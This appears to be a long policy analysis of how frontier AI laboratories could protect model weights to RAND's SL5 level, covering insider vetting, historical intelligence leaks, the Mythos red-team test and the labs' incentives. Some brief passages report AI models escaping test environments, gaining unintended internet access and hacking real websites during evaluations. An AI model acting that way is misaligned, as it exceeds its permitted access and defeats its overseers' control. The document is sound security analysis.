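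*What we know about the mystery woman at the center of Nvidia's spy scandal* (Scribner, 2026) describes questions about a businesswoman, her company and China's access to advanced AI chips. Because those questions concern the supply of chips, the controversy is little help in judging who could steal weights.

### How the US government vets people

A person can apply for a US security clearance only if an agency sponsors them and their official duties require access to classified information, according to a RAND report on federal vetting.

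The applicant fills in the SF-86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators then interview the applicant and people who know them, and check police, court, credit and government records. An official weighs the results under 13 guidelines, which cover subjects such as foreign influence and financial trouble. The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies also require a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions.

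Vetting continues after hiring. Clearance holders have to report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners. The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, but it now relies mainly on continuous vetting. Computers check criminal, financial and travel records and alert an analyst to changes.

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people with nuclear weapons duties, is stricter. It includes medical and psychological screening, and supervisors and colleagues have to report changes in behaviour. A commander can immediately suspend someone from nuclear duties because of heavy drinking, a family crisis or even a new medication, even if nobody suspects disloyalty. A similar rule could suit people with access to the weights, since intelligence services often try to recruit people in difficulty.

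This system is large and slow. About 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, around 1.3 million of them at the Top Secret level. In early 2025, the fastest 90 per cent of new Top Secret cases took about eight months on average, roughly twice the government's target. A laboratory that wants to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so would have to start vetting its people well before the decision.

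### How well the tools catch spies

Researchers have studied the polygraph far more than the other tools. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence in 2003. They found that the test could tell lies from truth better than chance when examiners asked about a specific incident, but was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

Vetting is hard mainly because spies are rare. The National Academies imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than they thought realistic. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A less sensitive setting would fail only 38 innocent people, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

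The polygraph may deter some spies from applying and lead others to confess, as its defenders argue, but it is least likely to deter a trained agent. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

No comparable public estimate exists for background investigations or continuous vetting. Both are good at finding debts, arrests and undeclared travel, but poor at finding someone with a clean record who decides to spy several years after being hired, which is how many known cases began. They can still make it harder to recruit spies by removing the easiest targets. The agenda by Gekker and colleagues includes vetting designed for sensitive AI work among its priorities, but not among the ten that their experts rated most important.

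### The private version

Thiergart and colleagues describe their five Sensitivity Levels as the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible for a private organization. The laboratory assigns a level to every position and reviews it each year.

| Level | Screening | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | "Private SF-86" disclosure packet, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
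| SenL-2 | Disclosure packet | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure packet, plus interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure packet covers much the same information as the government's form, but the company can check the answers only against private sources it may lawfully use. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lower levels to close observation of everything a custodian does on protected systems. A warning sign can lead to a new screening or immediate suspension of access.

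Screening employees every 13 months at SenL-5 instead of every 18 months at SenL-1 is a smaller improvement than one might expect across five levels. If someone agrees to spy at a random moment, the next scheduled screening is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half months away at SenL-5. All of Ding's uploads could have fallen between two SenL-1 screenings. Monitoring employees' network activity is more likely to catch a theft in progress, and a laboratory may be better at this than at background checks because it controls every machine its staff use.

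The draft requires two people to approve any critical operation. This rule, called dual authorisation, partly makes up for the limits of private vetting. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. This is stronger than requiring a second person to watch, because an observer can get tired and stop paying attention.

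The draft allows provisional access while vetting is under way if other controls compensate. A laboratory in a hurry could easily overuse that exception. The disclosure packets are also a risk, because they list each employee's debts, relatives and foreign friends. A laboratory would have to guard them almost as carefully as the weights. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken such records on 21.5 million people.

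### What a company cannot do

A company can't search the files of the FBI or the CIA, so it may hire someone the government already suspects. It can't compel a bank, a phone company or a former employer to hand over records. An applicant who lies to the company risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, but usually not the criminal charges that can follow a lie on the SF-86, the federal security clearance form.

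US federal law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff since 1988. An employer investigating a theft can ask a suspect to take one, but the suspect can refuse. Disability law restricts medical and psychological examinations, which would make it difficult to copy the nuclear programme too.

California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters, sets further limits. A company that hires an outside investigator has to tell the applicant what the investigation covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites testimony to the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A laboratory could use its own investigators, but it would generally have to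 share any public records they collected unless the applicant waived that right.

California employers also can't demand access to personal social media accounts, except in some investigations. State law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a custodian could resign and join a rival the following week. The draft's restrictions on former custodians would therefore have to focus on secrecy.

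In Illinois, companies need written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, which many secure entrances use. Employees can sue for $1,000 or more over a violation. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union limits how private employers, including laboratories with offices there, handle criminal records. Thiergart and colleagues' list of open questions includes monitoring in California and Illinois, and equivalent screening for foreigners and overseas offices.

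Some private companies already have more freedom to vet workers. US nuclear power plants, which Nevo cites as a precedent, screen workers under federal rules, with FBI criminal checks and psychological assessments. But the government grants these powers, so an AI laboratory can't adopt them on its own.

### Researchers born abroad

Vetting is especially difficult for AI laboratories because many of their best researchers come from other countries. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a survey of leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, in which 38 per cent of the researchers had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

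With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. Many of the 70 per cent have become citizens, but a laboratory that required citizenship would still lose many of its researchers. China recruits actively in the same field and would probably hire some of them.

Excluding people by origin may also be illegal. US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and it protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship status. The law exempts restrictions that the government imposes for national security, but a laboratory that adopted SL5 voluntarily could not rely on those exemptions. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to consider refugees and people granted asylum, a practice that SpaceX said export rules required. The department dropped the case in 2025. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management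 Standards* (2024) also forbids government vetting staff to discriminate unlawfully.

But export law can require a laboratory to restrict access by nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but it could impose a similar one on any laboratory.

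The article proposes vetting people by their ties to certain countries instead of their citizenship. Defence companies already have a similar rule, and their screeners look at regular travel to those countries, business interests there and continuing contact with their agents or nationals. Most laboratory staff would need only a basic check, while the few who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny.

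Screening people for ties and weaknesses that a state could exploit, rather than for nationality, seems better for security as well as fairness. A ban on foreigners would miss an American with gambling debts or a strong sympathy for another country, and it would have missed Abouammo, who was a US citizen. But ties overlap with origin. Someone who grew up in China is more likely to have parents there whom the state could threaten, so even a fair test would exclude more people of Chinese origin, some of whom would have done nothing wrong. A laboratory could soften this by giving the people it excludes important work away from the weights, at full pay and rank.

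### Should only a few dozen people have access?

RAND's benchmarks already limit how many people can copy the weights to 20, and how many can work with them directly on an isolated network to 50. One reason to keep these numbers small is that each additional person adds risk. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of working for a foreign service at some point over several years, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 18 per cent for 20 people and 40 per cent for 50. The 1 per cent figure is invented for illustration.

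| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 4% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% |

The last column matters most under a two-person rule, because two spies could approve each other's requests. With 30 people, the laboratory can also interview everyone in depth and notice when somebody changes.

RAND adds that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read all its weights. Researchers can send it questions or run approved measurements through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

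Opponents can answer that a state would concentrate on whoever remained. If that raised the risk for each of the 30 people to 5 per cent, the chance of at least two spies would be 45 per cent. This is still well below 80 per cent, but much of the benefit would be gone. Staff lists are also hard to keep secret when people describe their jobs online.

A short list of people authorized to read the weights may be misleading, because administrators, maintenance engineers and the people who sign code can all help someone reach the weights without that authorization. A laboratory that counted only the official custodians could report 30 people when 200 could cause a leak.

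Research would also suffer, because approved measurements cannot cover every new idea. Fewer people could notice if the laboratory's own leaders misused the model.

The draft's building rules make a very small group impractical. Keeping two custodians in a Red Zone around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, which requires about ten people once holidays and illness are included. Three sites would need about 30 custodians, not counting anyone needed to escort researchers.

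Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish permission to copy the weights out of the enclave from permission to run experiments on them inside it. Almost nobody needs to copy the weights out, so a laboratory could limit that permission to a few dozen people, or even fewer, with little disruption to its work. It could allow several hundred researchers to run experiments inside the enclave if the software and the limit on outgoing data prevented copying. The limit on who can copy the weights would then depend on those controls working.

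Limiting access to the weights does little to protect research ideas. RAND notes that a laboratory can keep weights in one place, whereas ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Many more employees need to know a model's architecture than need access to its weights, so a spy in an ordinary research job could still steal a great deal.

### Protecting the people who remain

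The fewer custodians there are, the more valuable each one is to an attacker. Besides bodyguards, RAND recommends counterintelligence support, which could include briefings on how recruiters work, advice before travel and someone to call about a suspicious approach.

Nevo suggests special protection in the future for people who could undermine an important system's security on their own. Bodyguards are expensive. Having one guard with one person at all times takes about five guards, so 30 custodians would need 150. The laboratory would also have to vet the guards, since each would know a custodian's home, habits and family. It would be better if no one could undermine the system alone. Splitting keys among several custodians in different places may achieve more than bodyguards, because kidnapping or threatening one custodian would no longer be enough.

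A laboratory can't know as much as a government about which foreign intelligence officers are active or whom they have approached. Nevo wants a clear procedure for employees to report threats to the government, and faster security clearances so that key staff can receive classified warnings. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, wrote in 2025 that an intelligence bill then under discussion would extend counterintelligence work to AI laboratories. Bodyguards in California can't protect an employee's parents in another country, and the US government may be unable to either.

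The most useful protection for that employee may be a safe way to report a threat. Under the draft standard, a warning sign can lead to suspension, so someone who admits that a foreign service has threatened their family could lose their access and perhaps their career. A laboratory that wants to hear about such threats early would have to promise in advance that people who report them will keep their pay and position, even if they must stop working near the weights.

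## What do breaches of intelligence agencies show about whether this can work?

American intelligence agencies already do much of what SL5 would require. They vet their staff more thoroughly than a company legally can, work in SCIFs and keep their most sensitive files on isolated networks. They have still lost secrets many times. RAND lists several of these agencies, along with Google and Microsoft, among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Sceptics conclude that a company with fewer powers and less experience has no realistic chance against a top state.

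The sceptics are probably right if the agencies lost their secrets despite having the controls that SL5 relies on, but the breaches are weaker evidence about SL5 if those controls were missing or switched off.

### Seven losses compared

| Case | How long it lasted | What was lost | What failed | Relevant SL5 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | 1985–1994 | Names of agents, bundles of documents | Nobody stopped him carrying papers out; reviewers accepted his story about his wealth | Review of printed pages, but no defence against memory |
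| Robert Hanssen, FBI | 1979–2001, with gaps | About 6,000 pages and two dozen disks | He could search files unrelated to his work | Narrow access, close monitoring |
| Edward Snowden, NSA | About 10 months, 2012–2013 | Up to 1.5 million documents | An administrator could copy files alone | Two-person rule, ban on personal devices |
| Shadow Brokers, NSA | Unknown; published 2016–2017 | A collection of hacking tools | Unknown | Impossible to judge |
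| Vault 7, CIA | Unnoticed for about a year, 2016–2017 | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | No monitoring, weak control of drives | Two-person rule, limits on media, protected logs |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | About a year, 2014–2015 | Records on 21.5 million people | Many logins needed only a password | Multifactor logins, air gap |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | More than a year, 2022–2023 | Probably hundreds of documents | Supervisors saw warning signs and left his access in place | Suspension of access, review of printed pages |

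Ames and Hanssen are the strongest evidence against relying on vetting. Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house and told colleagues that his wife's family had money. Hanssen searched the FBI's case files for his name to find out whether anyone suspected him. The FBI identified him only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for the file on him, which a laboratory could not do.

But the most damaging secrets these two men sold were very short. The Soviet Union executed about ten of the agents Ames betrayed, and he could have passed on all their names from memory. An insider could not memorise a model's weights, which can take up a terabyte.

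Snowden's case is closer to a theft of weights because he copied files in bulk. A congressional committee put the total at 1.5 million documents, a figure Snowden disputes. He worked as a system administrator for part of the time. After the leak, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for administrators, which SL5 would include from the start. Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop. Under the draft standard, a laboratory can suspend someone's access over a warning sign like that, but a manager still has to decide to do it.

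OPM was the government's personnel office, and its systems were connected to the internet. It would have failed RAND's lower security levels, so its breach is weak evidence about SL5. So is a more recent breach. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An anonymous source told DiMolfetta that the attack did not affect classified systems, which, if true, is mildly encouraging for isolation.

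Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, got the NSA's hacking tools. While looking for the source, investigators searched the home of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, and seized what prosecutors estimated at 50 terabytes of data, enough to hold 25 copies of a two-terabyte model. He had been taking material home for about 20 years. Much of the data may not have been secret, and prosecutors never showed that he gave any of it to anyone.

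### Vault 7 and the size of a model

The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is the closest known parallel to a theft of model weights. The files were large and were stored on a closed network in a secure building.

Joshua Schulte wrote such tools for the CIA. According to SecureWorld (2024), the agency revoked his administrator privileges in 2016 after an internal dispute, but he had secretly kept a way to regain access. He used that access to copy the archive, then sent the copy to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this the largest data breach in the CIA's history. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for espionage and other crimes.

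The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is nearly 190 times the lower one, so investigators with full access to the agency's systems had only a vague idea of how much he had taken. Schneier, in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, quotes an account of the trial that points to about one terabyte and adds that the CIA later became more certain of the amount. Even 180 gigabytes would hold a two-terabyte model compressed about 11 times.

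The CIA didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks published the files, according to TechTarget. The system didn't monitor users' activity and had no robust way to audit its servers. The task force also found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media. It warned that if a state had taken the files and not published them, the CIA might still not have known.

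RAND's SL5 rules would have made this theft much harder. Schulte would have had a colleague beside him and could not have brought in his own drive. Under the limit for a two-terabyte model, each approved disc could have held only 20 gigabytes, so he would have needed nine discs for the lowest estimate of how much he took and 1,700 for the highest. Several people would have had to approve each disc. Prosecutors said he deleted log files to hide what he had done, but copies sent over a one-way link to a separate network would have been out of his reach.

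None of these controls was new in 2016, though, and the CIA had the money and expertise to use them. The task force found that the unit had prioritised building its tools over protecting them. A laboratory competing to release the next model would be under pressure to do the same. Vault 7 is therefore better evidence that organisations leave themselves open to theft by neglecting strict controls than that the controls don't work.

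### Did an AI model break into classified networks?

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, when it might have been expected to take weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source.

Warner was speaking on 11 June at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), a hearing about innovation and affordability. The four witnesses came from a trade association and three policy institutes, and none spoke for the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing that developers should be required to test advanced models before release.

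Later accounts were less dramatic. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who confirmed that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run tests together. Mythos had identified some flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the work as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own defences, and says nobody has claimed a real compromise.

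The quotation spread widely after Shashank Joshi used it in an article for The Economist. Joshi later wrote that taking it literally would be a mistake, and that he should have added caveats. Another US official reportedly said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, who did contrast hours with weeks but was talking about a red team testing internal networks.

Security specialists also questioned how much the test proved. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams points out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria says Mythos needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws. That reassurance may not last, given how OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face.

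Williams's point is a good argument for air gaps, but air gaps don't help against people already on the inside, as Schulte, Snowden and Martin were. The draft standard would also have a laboratory's researchers use its strongest model on the same outer network they work on. A dishonest researcher could ask the model to find a way into the Weight Enclave, and the laboratory would rely on its own monitoring and the model's refusals to prevent it.

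An enclave should at least be a harder target than the networks in the test. IANS attributes the problem to old and custom-built systems that are difficult to modernise, whereas an enclave would be new and run very little software. But a state attacking a laboratory would probably have a tool comparable to Mythos, since Finley reports that more than 100 security specialists and industry leaders wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

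### The cases nobody hears about

A list of famous breaches leaves out all the files that never leaked. There are presumably many of these, but agencies don't announce when they have kept a secret.

The number of people with access matters too. Suppose that 13 of the roughly 1.3 million people eligible for Top Secret information carried out major thefts over ten years, a rate of one theft per million person-years. At that rate, a laboratory that gave 300 people access to its weights for five years, or 1,500 person-years, would have a 0.15 per cent chance of a theft. Even if those 13 were only one in a hundred of the thefts that actually happened, the chance would be about 14 per cent.

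That calculation understates the laboratory's risk, because foreign services have little interest in most people with clearances, while an OC5 operation would concentrate on the 300. But it shows why a small group can be safer than a huge bureaucracy with equally good vetting.

Successful thefts also stay secret. The public learned about Snowden, the Shadow Brokers, Vault 7 and Teixeira because someone published the material. A state that stole weights would have strong reason to keep quiet. Ames and Hanssen sold secrets to a state that kept quiet, and were caught only after about nine and 22 years respectively. RAND's national-security experts knew of many state attacks that never became public. The public record therefore omits both successful defences and successful thefts, and nobody outside the agencies can tell which it omits more of.

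### Keys and nuclear weapons

Some secrets and objects have a better record than agency files. One is the key that authenticates the top level of the internet's address system, which has been in use since 2010 inside hardware security modules (HSMs) at two American sites. Staff and outside volunteers use it about four times a year in filmed ceremonies, and no one can use it alone. There is no publicly known case of anyone stealing this key, or of anyone copying a major certificate authority's root key out of an HSM.

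Attackers have got around such devices, however. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one of them to spy on Google users in Iran. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, but the intruders controlled the computers that sent the HSMs certificates to sign. An attacker who did the same to a secure weight module could use the model without obtaining the weights. That would be a serious breach, but the laboratory could end it by disconnecting the machine.

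Keys stored outside such devices have been less secure. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. In 2024 a federal review board found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

American nuclear weapons have coded locks, and nobody may be alone with one. Nobody is publicly known to have stolen one or detonated one without authority. But the system has had embarrassing failures. In 2007 an air force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the outer wall of a building in Tennessee that stored weapons-grade uranium.

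The designs were much harder to protect than the weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, four years before the first Soviet test. Weights have something in common with both. They are too large to carry out in someone's head, the way Fuchs could carry a design, but a thief can copy them without anything going missing.

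Model weights are also used far more heavily than a root key or a warhead. A key that people need four times a year can stay locked up the rest of the time, and witnesses can attend every use. A model answers requests from many people all day, on thousands of chips. The good security record of keys and warheads supports locking weights inside devices with very few functions and keeping a spare copy offline. It is much weaker evidence for the security of an enclave where hundreds of researchers run experiments.

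### Can anyone put a number on the odds?

Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued only over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the whole approach to SL4 and SL5. The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to a laboratory's productivity, collaboration and culture.

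Breaches of intelligence agencies provide evidence for both optimism and pessimism. Ordinary SL3 controls, such as limits on who can copy files, might have stopped Snowden and Schulte. But neither man had the thousand specialists and billion dollars of an OC5 operation, so stopping them would be weak evidence that a defender could stop one. The cases of Ames and Hanssen are grounds for pessimism, because both men spied for years before they were caught. Both had volunteered to Moscow, and a state that actively sought out insiders might do better.

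An online exchange about SL5 shows how much depends on exactly what the security is meant to achieve. One participant suggested that good enough security would give a top-priority Chinese operation an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that no set of measures could achieve even 80 per cent. This critic had at first pictured one of the Chinese state's top three priorities of any kind, on a par with its own survival, while the first participant meant one of its top three cyber operations of the year. After they cleared this up, the critic still thought the target unreasonable for a file in constant use.

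The critic also expected organisations to reject the isolation and supply chain rules, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The CIA's experience makes that prediction plausible.

Even the optimistic figure is less reassuring over a longer period. If the chance of holding out is 80 per cent for each two-year period, the chance of holding out for six years is about 51 per cent. At 90 per cent, it is about 73 per cent. Two years might be enough for weights, though, because newer models soon overtake an old one. Nine years of protection would probably be enough for a model but not for an agent's name, which can remain dangerous to reveal for decades.

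Neither the 80 per cent nor any other figure can be derived from these breaches, because that would require knowing how many top-priority operations states have mounted against defences like these, and how many failed. The cases do show that clearances, a secure building and an isolated network are not enough by themselves, since Schulte got past all three. They don't show how the full set of SL5 measures would perform, because no organisation is publicly known to have run all of them together against a top-priority state operation. A red team from an intelligence service could attack a mock SL5 site and count how often it reached the weights. The NSA has shown with Mythos that it can run such exercises on its own networks, but it has not published the results.

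## Why does no commercial laboratory meet this level?

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 "is currently not possible". It has since concluded that purpose-built sites that only run finished models could reach SL5 with existing technology. The best-known laboratories still appear to be about two levels short of SL5.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Anthropic disputed the Financial Times' description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly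 Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

An outside review can miss defences that a company keeps secret, so the exact rating is uncertain, but Anthropic's own documents suggest a similar one. Its February 2026 risk report says its security should make theft difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company that makes this exception may well fall just short of it. Faisal writes that in August Anthropic conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and added that no frontier developer's was.

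Some individual defences are better than the overall rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but notes that Anthropic already blocks unapproved programs, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are a step towards another SL4 measure, though they rely on network controls rather than hardware.

Several incidents in 2026 showed how much basic security work remains. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' products. In April, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.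 These intruders had far fewer resources than an OC5 operation, although breaking into a company is not the same as copying its weights.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's models escaped. An SL5 laboratory has to know at all times which of its machines are connected to the outside.

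### What doesn't exist, and what doesn't fit the business

SL5 requires some hardware that nobody makes, such as a secure weight module or a leading-edge AI chip known for certain to be free of tampering. But missing hardware can't explain why the laboratories are still around SL3, because many SL4 measures, such as a security team of about 100 people, require no new technology.

Other SL5 measures are possible but conflict with the way AI companies work.

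| Ordinary practice | What SL5 would require |
|---|---|
| Selling answers to the public | No outside customers under the draft standard, or devices that nobody has built under RAND's benchmark |
| Running copies of the model in many data centres | The same protection for every copy |
| Renting space from cloud companies | Vetting, escorts and inspections that cover the cloud company's staff and equipment |
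| Changing the code constantly | Only tested and signed code near the weights |
| Letting most staff use the best model | A terminal inside a Red Zone for each of them |

The most serious conflict is between isolation and public access, though isolation doesn't rule out all customers. Anthropic already sells a version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret networks, which are isolated and government-accredited. Users need security clearances and have to work from approved locations. This works because these customers were already using the isolated networks before Claude was offered there, but a company selling a chatbot to the public can't ask its users to travel to a secure building.

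Renting data centres creates a different problem, because the cloud company's employees control physical access and replace the hardware. A laboratory can write security rules into the contract, but it can't easily vet another company's workforce or inspect every server. Vetting and inspection may become easier as laboratories build their own sites. In October, Anthropic added goals for data-centre security to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, because it was building more of its own data centres.

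The rule on signed code may be harder to follow now than when RAND wrote its benchmarks. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's August risk report that Claude has replaced people in most of the company's internal code reviews. A laboratory could also let an AI approve code for a Weight Enclave, but the signature would mean only that one model had approved code written by another.

Use of the best model also extends beyond a few specialists. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, data generation and tasks the models carry out on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Moving all that work into Red Zones would change nearly everyone's job.

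### What the laboratories could buy

Laboratories could have more guards, hardware inspectors and better internal tools if they were willing to pay for them, and lack of money is not a convincing excuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, more than six times the maximum budget of an OC5 operation. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

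Lack of time is one obstacle. Mowshowitz says OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on Slack because nobody has the time to work out something better. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they would need isolated systems, stricter supply chains and tighter limits on staff access. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) points out that these measures could slow model development.

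Anthropic's roadmap is one example of this choice. One of the company's "moonshot" projects is a mock research environment with extreme security. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on a long list of more ordinary improvements. It also said it was "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

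By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and begun using some of the necessary controls. Most of the effort had gone into measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. Anthropic had not concentrated on matching physical security, "in favor of other work".

This order of work is defensible, since a shielded building is little use to a company whose systems outsiders can enter through a contractor's account. But even a company with a public goal of extreme security put more urgent tasks ahead of the work most specific to SL5.

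### Who bears the cost of a theft?

A common economic explanation is that a laboratory pays the full cost of security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the laboratory $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion, through cyberattacks or a shift in military power, for example. If SL5 cut the chance of theft from 30 to 10 per cent, it would save the laboratory $4 billion on average and society as a whole $44 billion. If SL5 cost $10 billion in construction and lost sales, it would be well worth the price to society but not to the laboratory. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever most of the harm falls on outsiders.

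Competition makes this worse, because a state may need only one copy of a frontier model. If two laboratories have similar models and each has a 30 per cent chance of losing its weights, the state has a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one set. If SL5 cuts a laboratory's risk to 10 per cent, the state's chance falls to 37 per cent when one laboratory adopts it and 19 per cent when both do. The laboratory that goes first pays the whole cost and may lose customers to its rival, which remains an easier target for the state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore calls for the companies to make commitments jointly. It finds no sign that the government will compel them, and says they have "powerful incentives" to do little more than they do now.

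Laboratories have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, but those reasons are much stronger against some thieves than others. Laboratories have spent fortunes on training, and a competitor with a copy could undercut them. A criminal who publishes a model also damages its owner's business immediately, whereas an intelligence service that uses its copy in secret takes no customers, and the laboratory may never learn of the theft. Commercial self-interest should therefore lead laboratories to pay for defences against criminals and dishonest employees, which is roughly SL3, the level they are at now.

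Two things could give a laboratory more reason of its own to protect its weights. A state might give stolen weights to its own companies, which would then compete for the same customers. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research also has more to lose if someone secretly copies it, because the thief could use the copy to catch up.

The companies also accept some delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes the steps in the essay as unilateral, and under the incentive argument a company should avoid unilateral steps. But while six weeks is enough time to fix known weaknesses, it is too short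 to build a shielded data hall. Earlier that month, a group had said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

Companies cooperate more easily when it doesn't slow them down. The Frontier Model Forum runs a system through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats. Security leaders from the industry also advised the team behind the draft SL5 standard, so at least some people inside these companies take the goal seriously, but their advice doesn't oblige their employers to meet the standard.

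### What developers have promised

Anthropic has promised to research this level of security but has not promised a date for reaching it. Under its safety policy, it plans to complete its "moonshot" security research projects by the time its models can automate AI research. Mowshowitz quotes the projects' aim as "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", which appears to describe SL5. According to Anthropic's roadmap, its goals may change, though the company will try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them.

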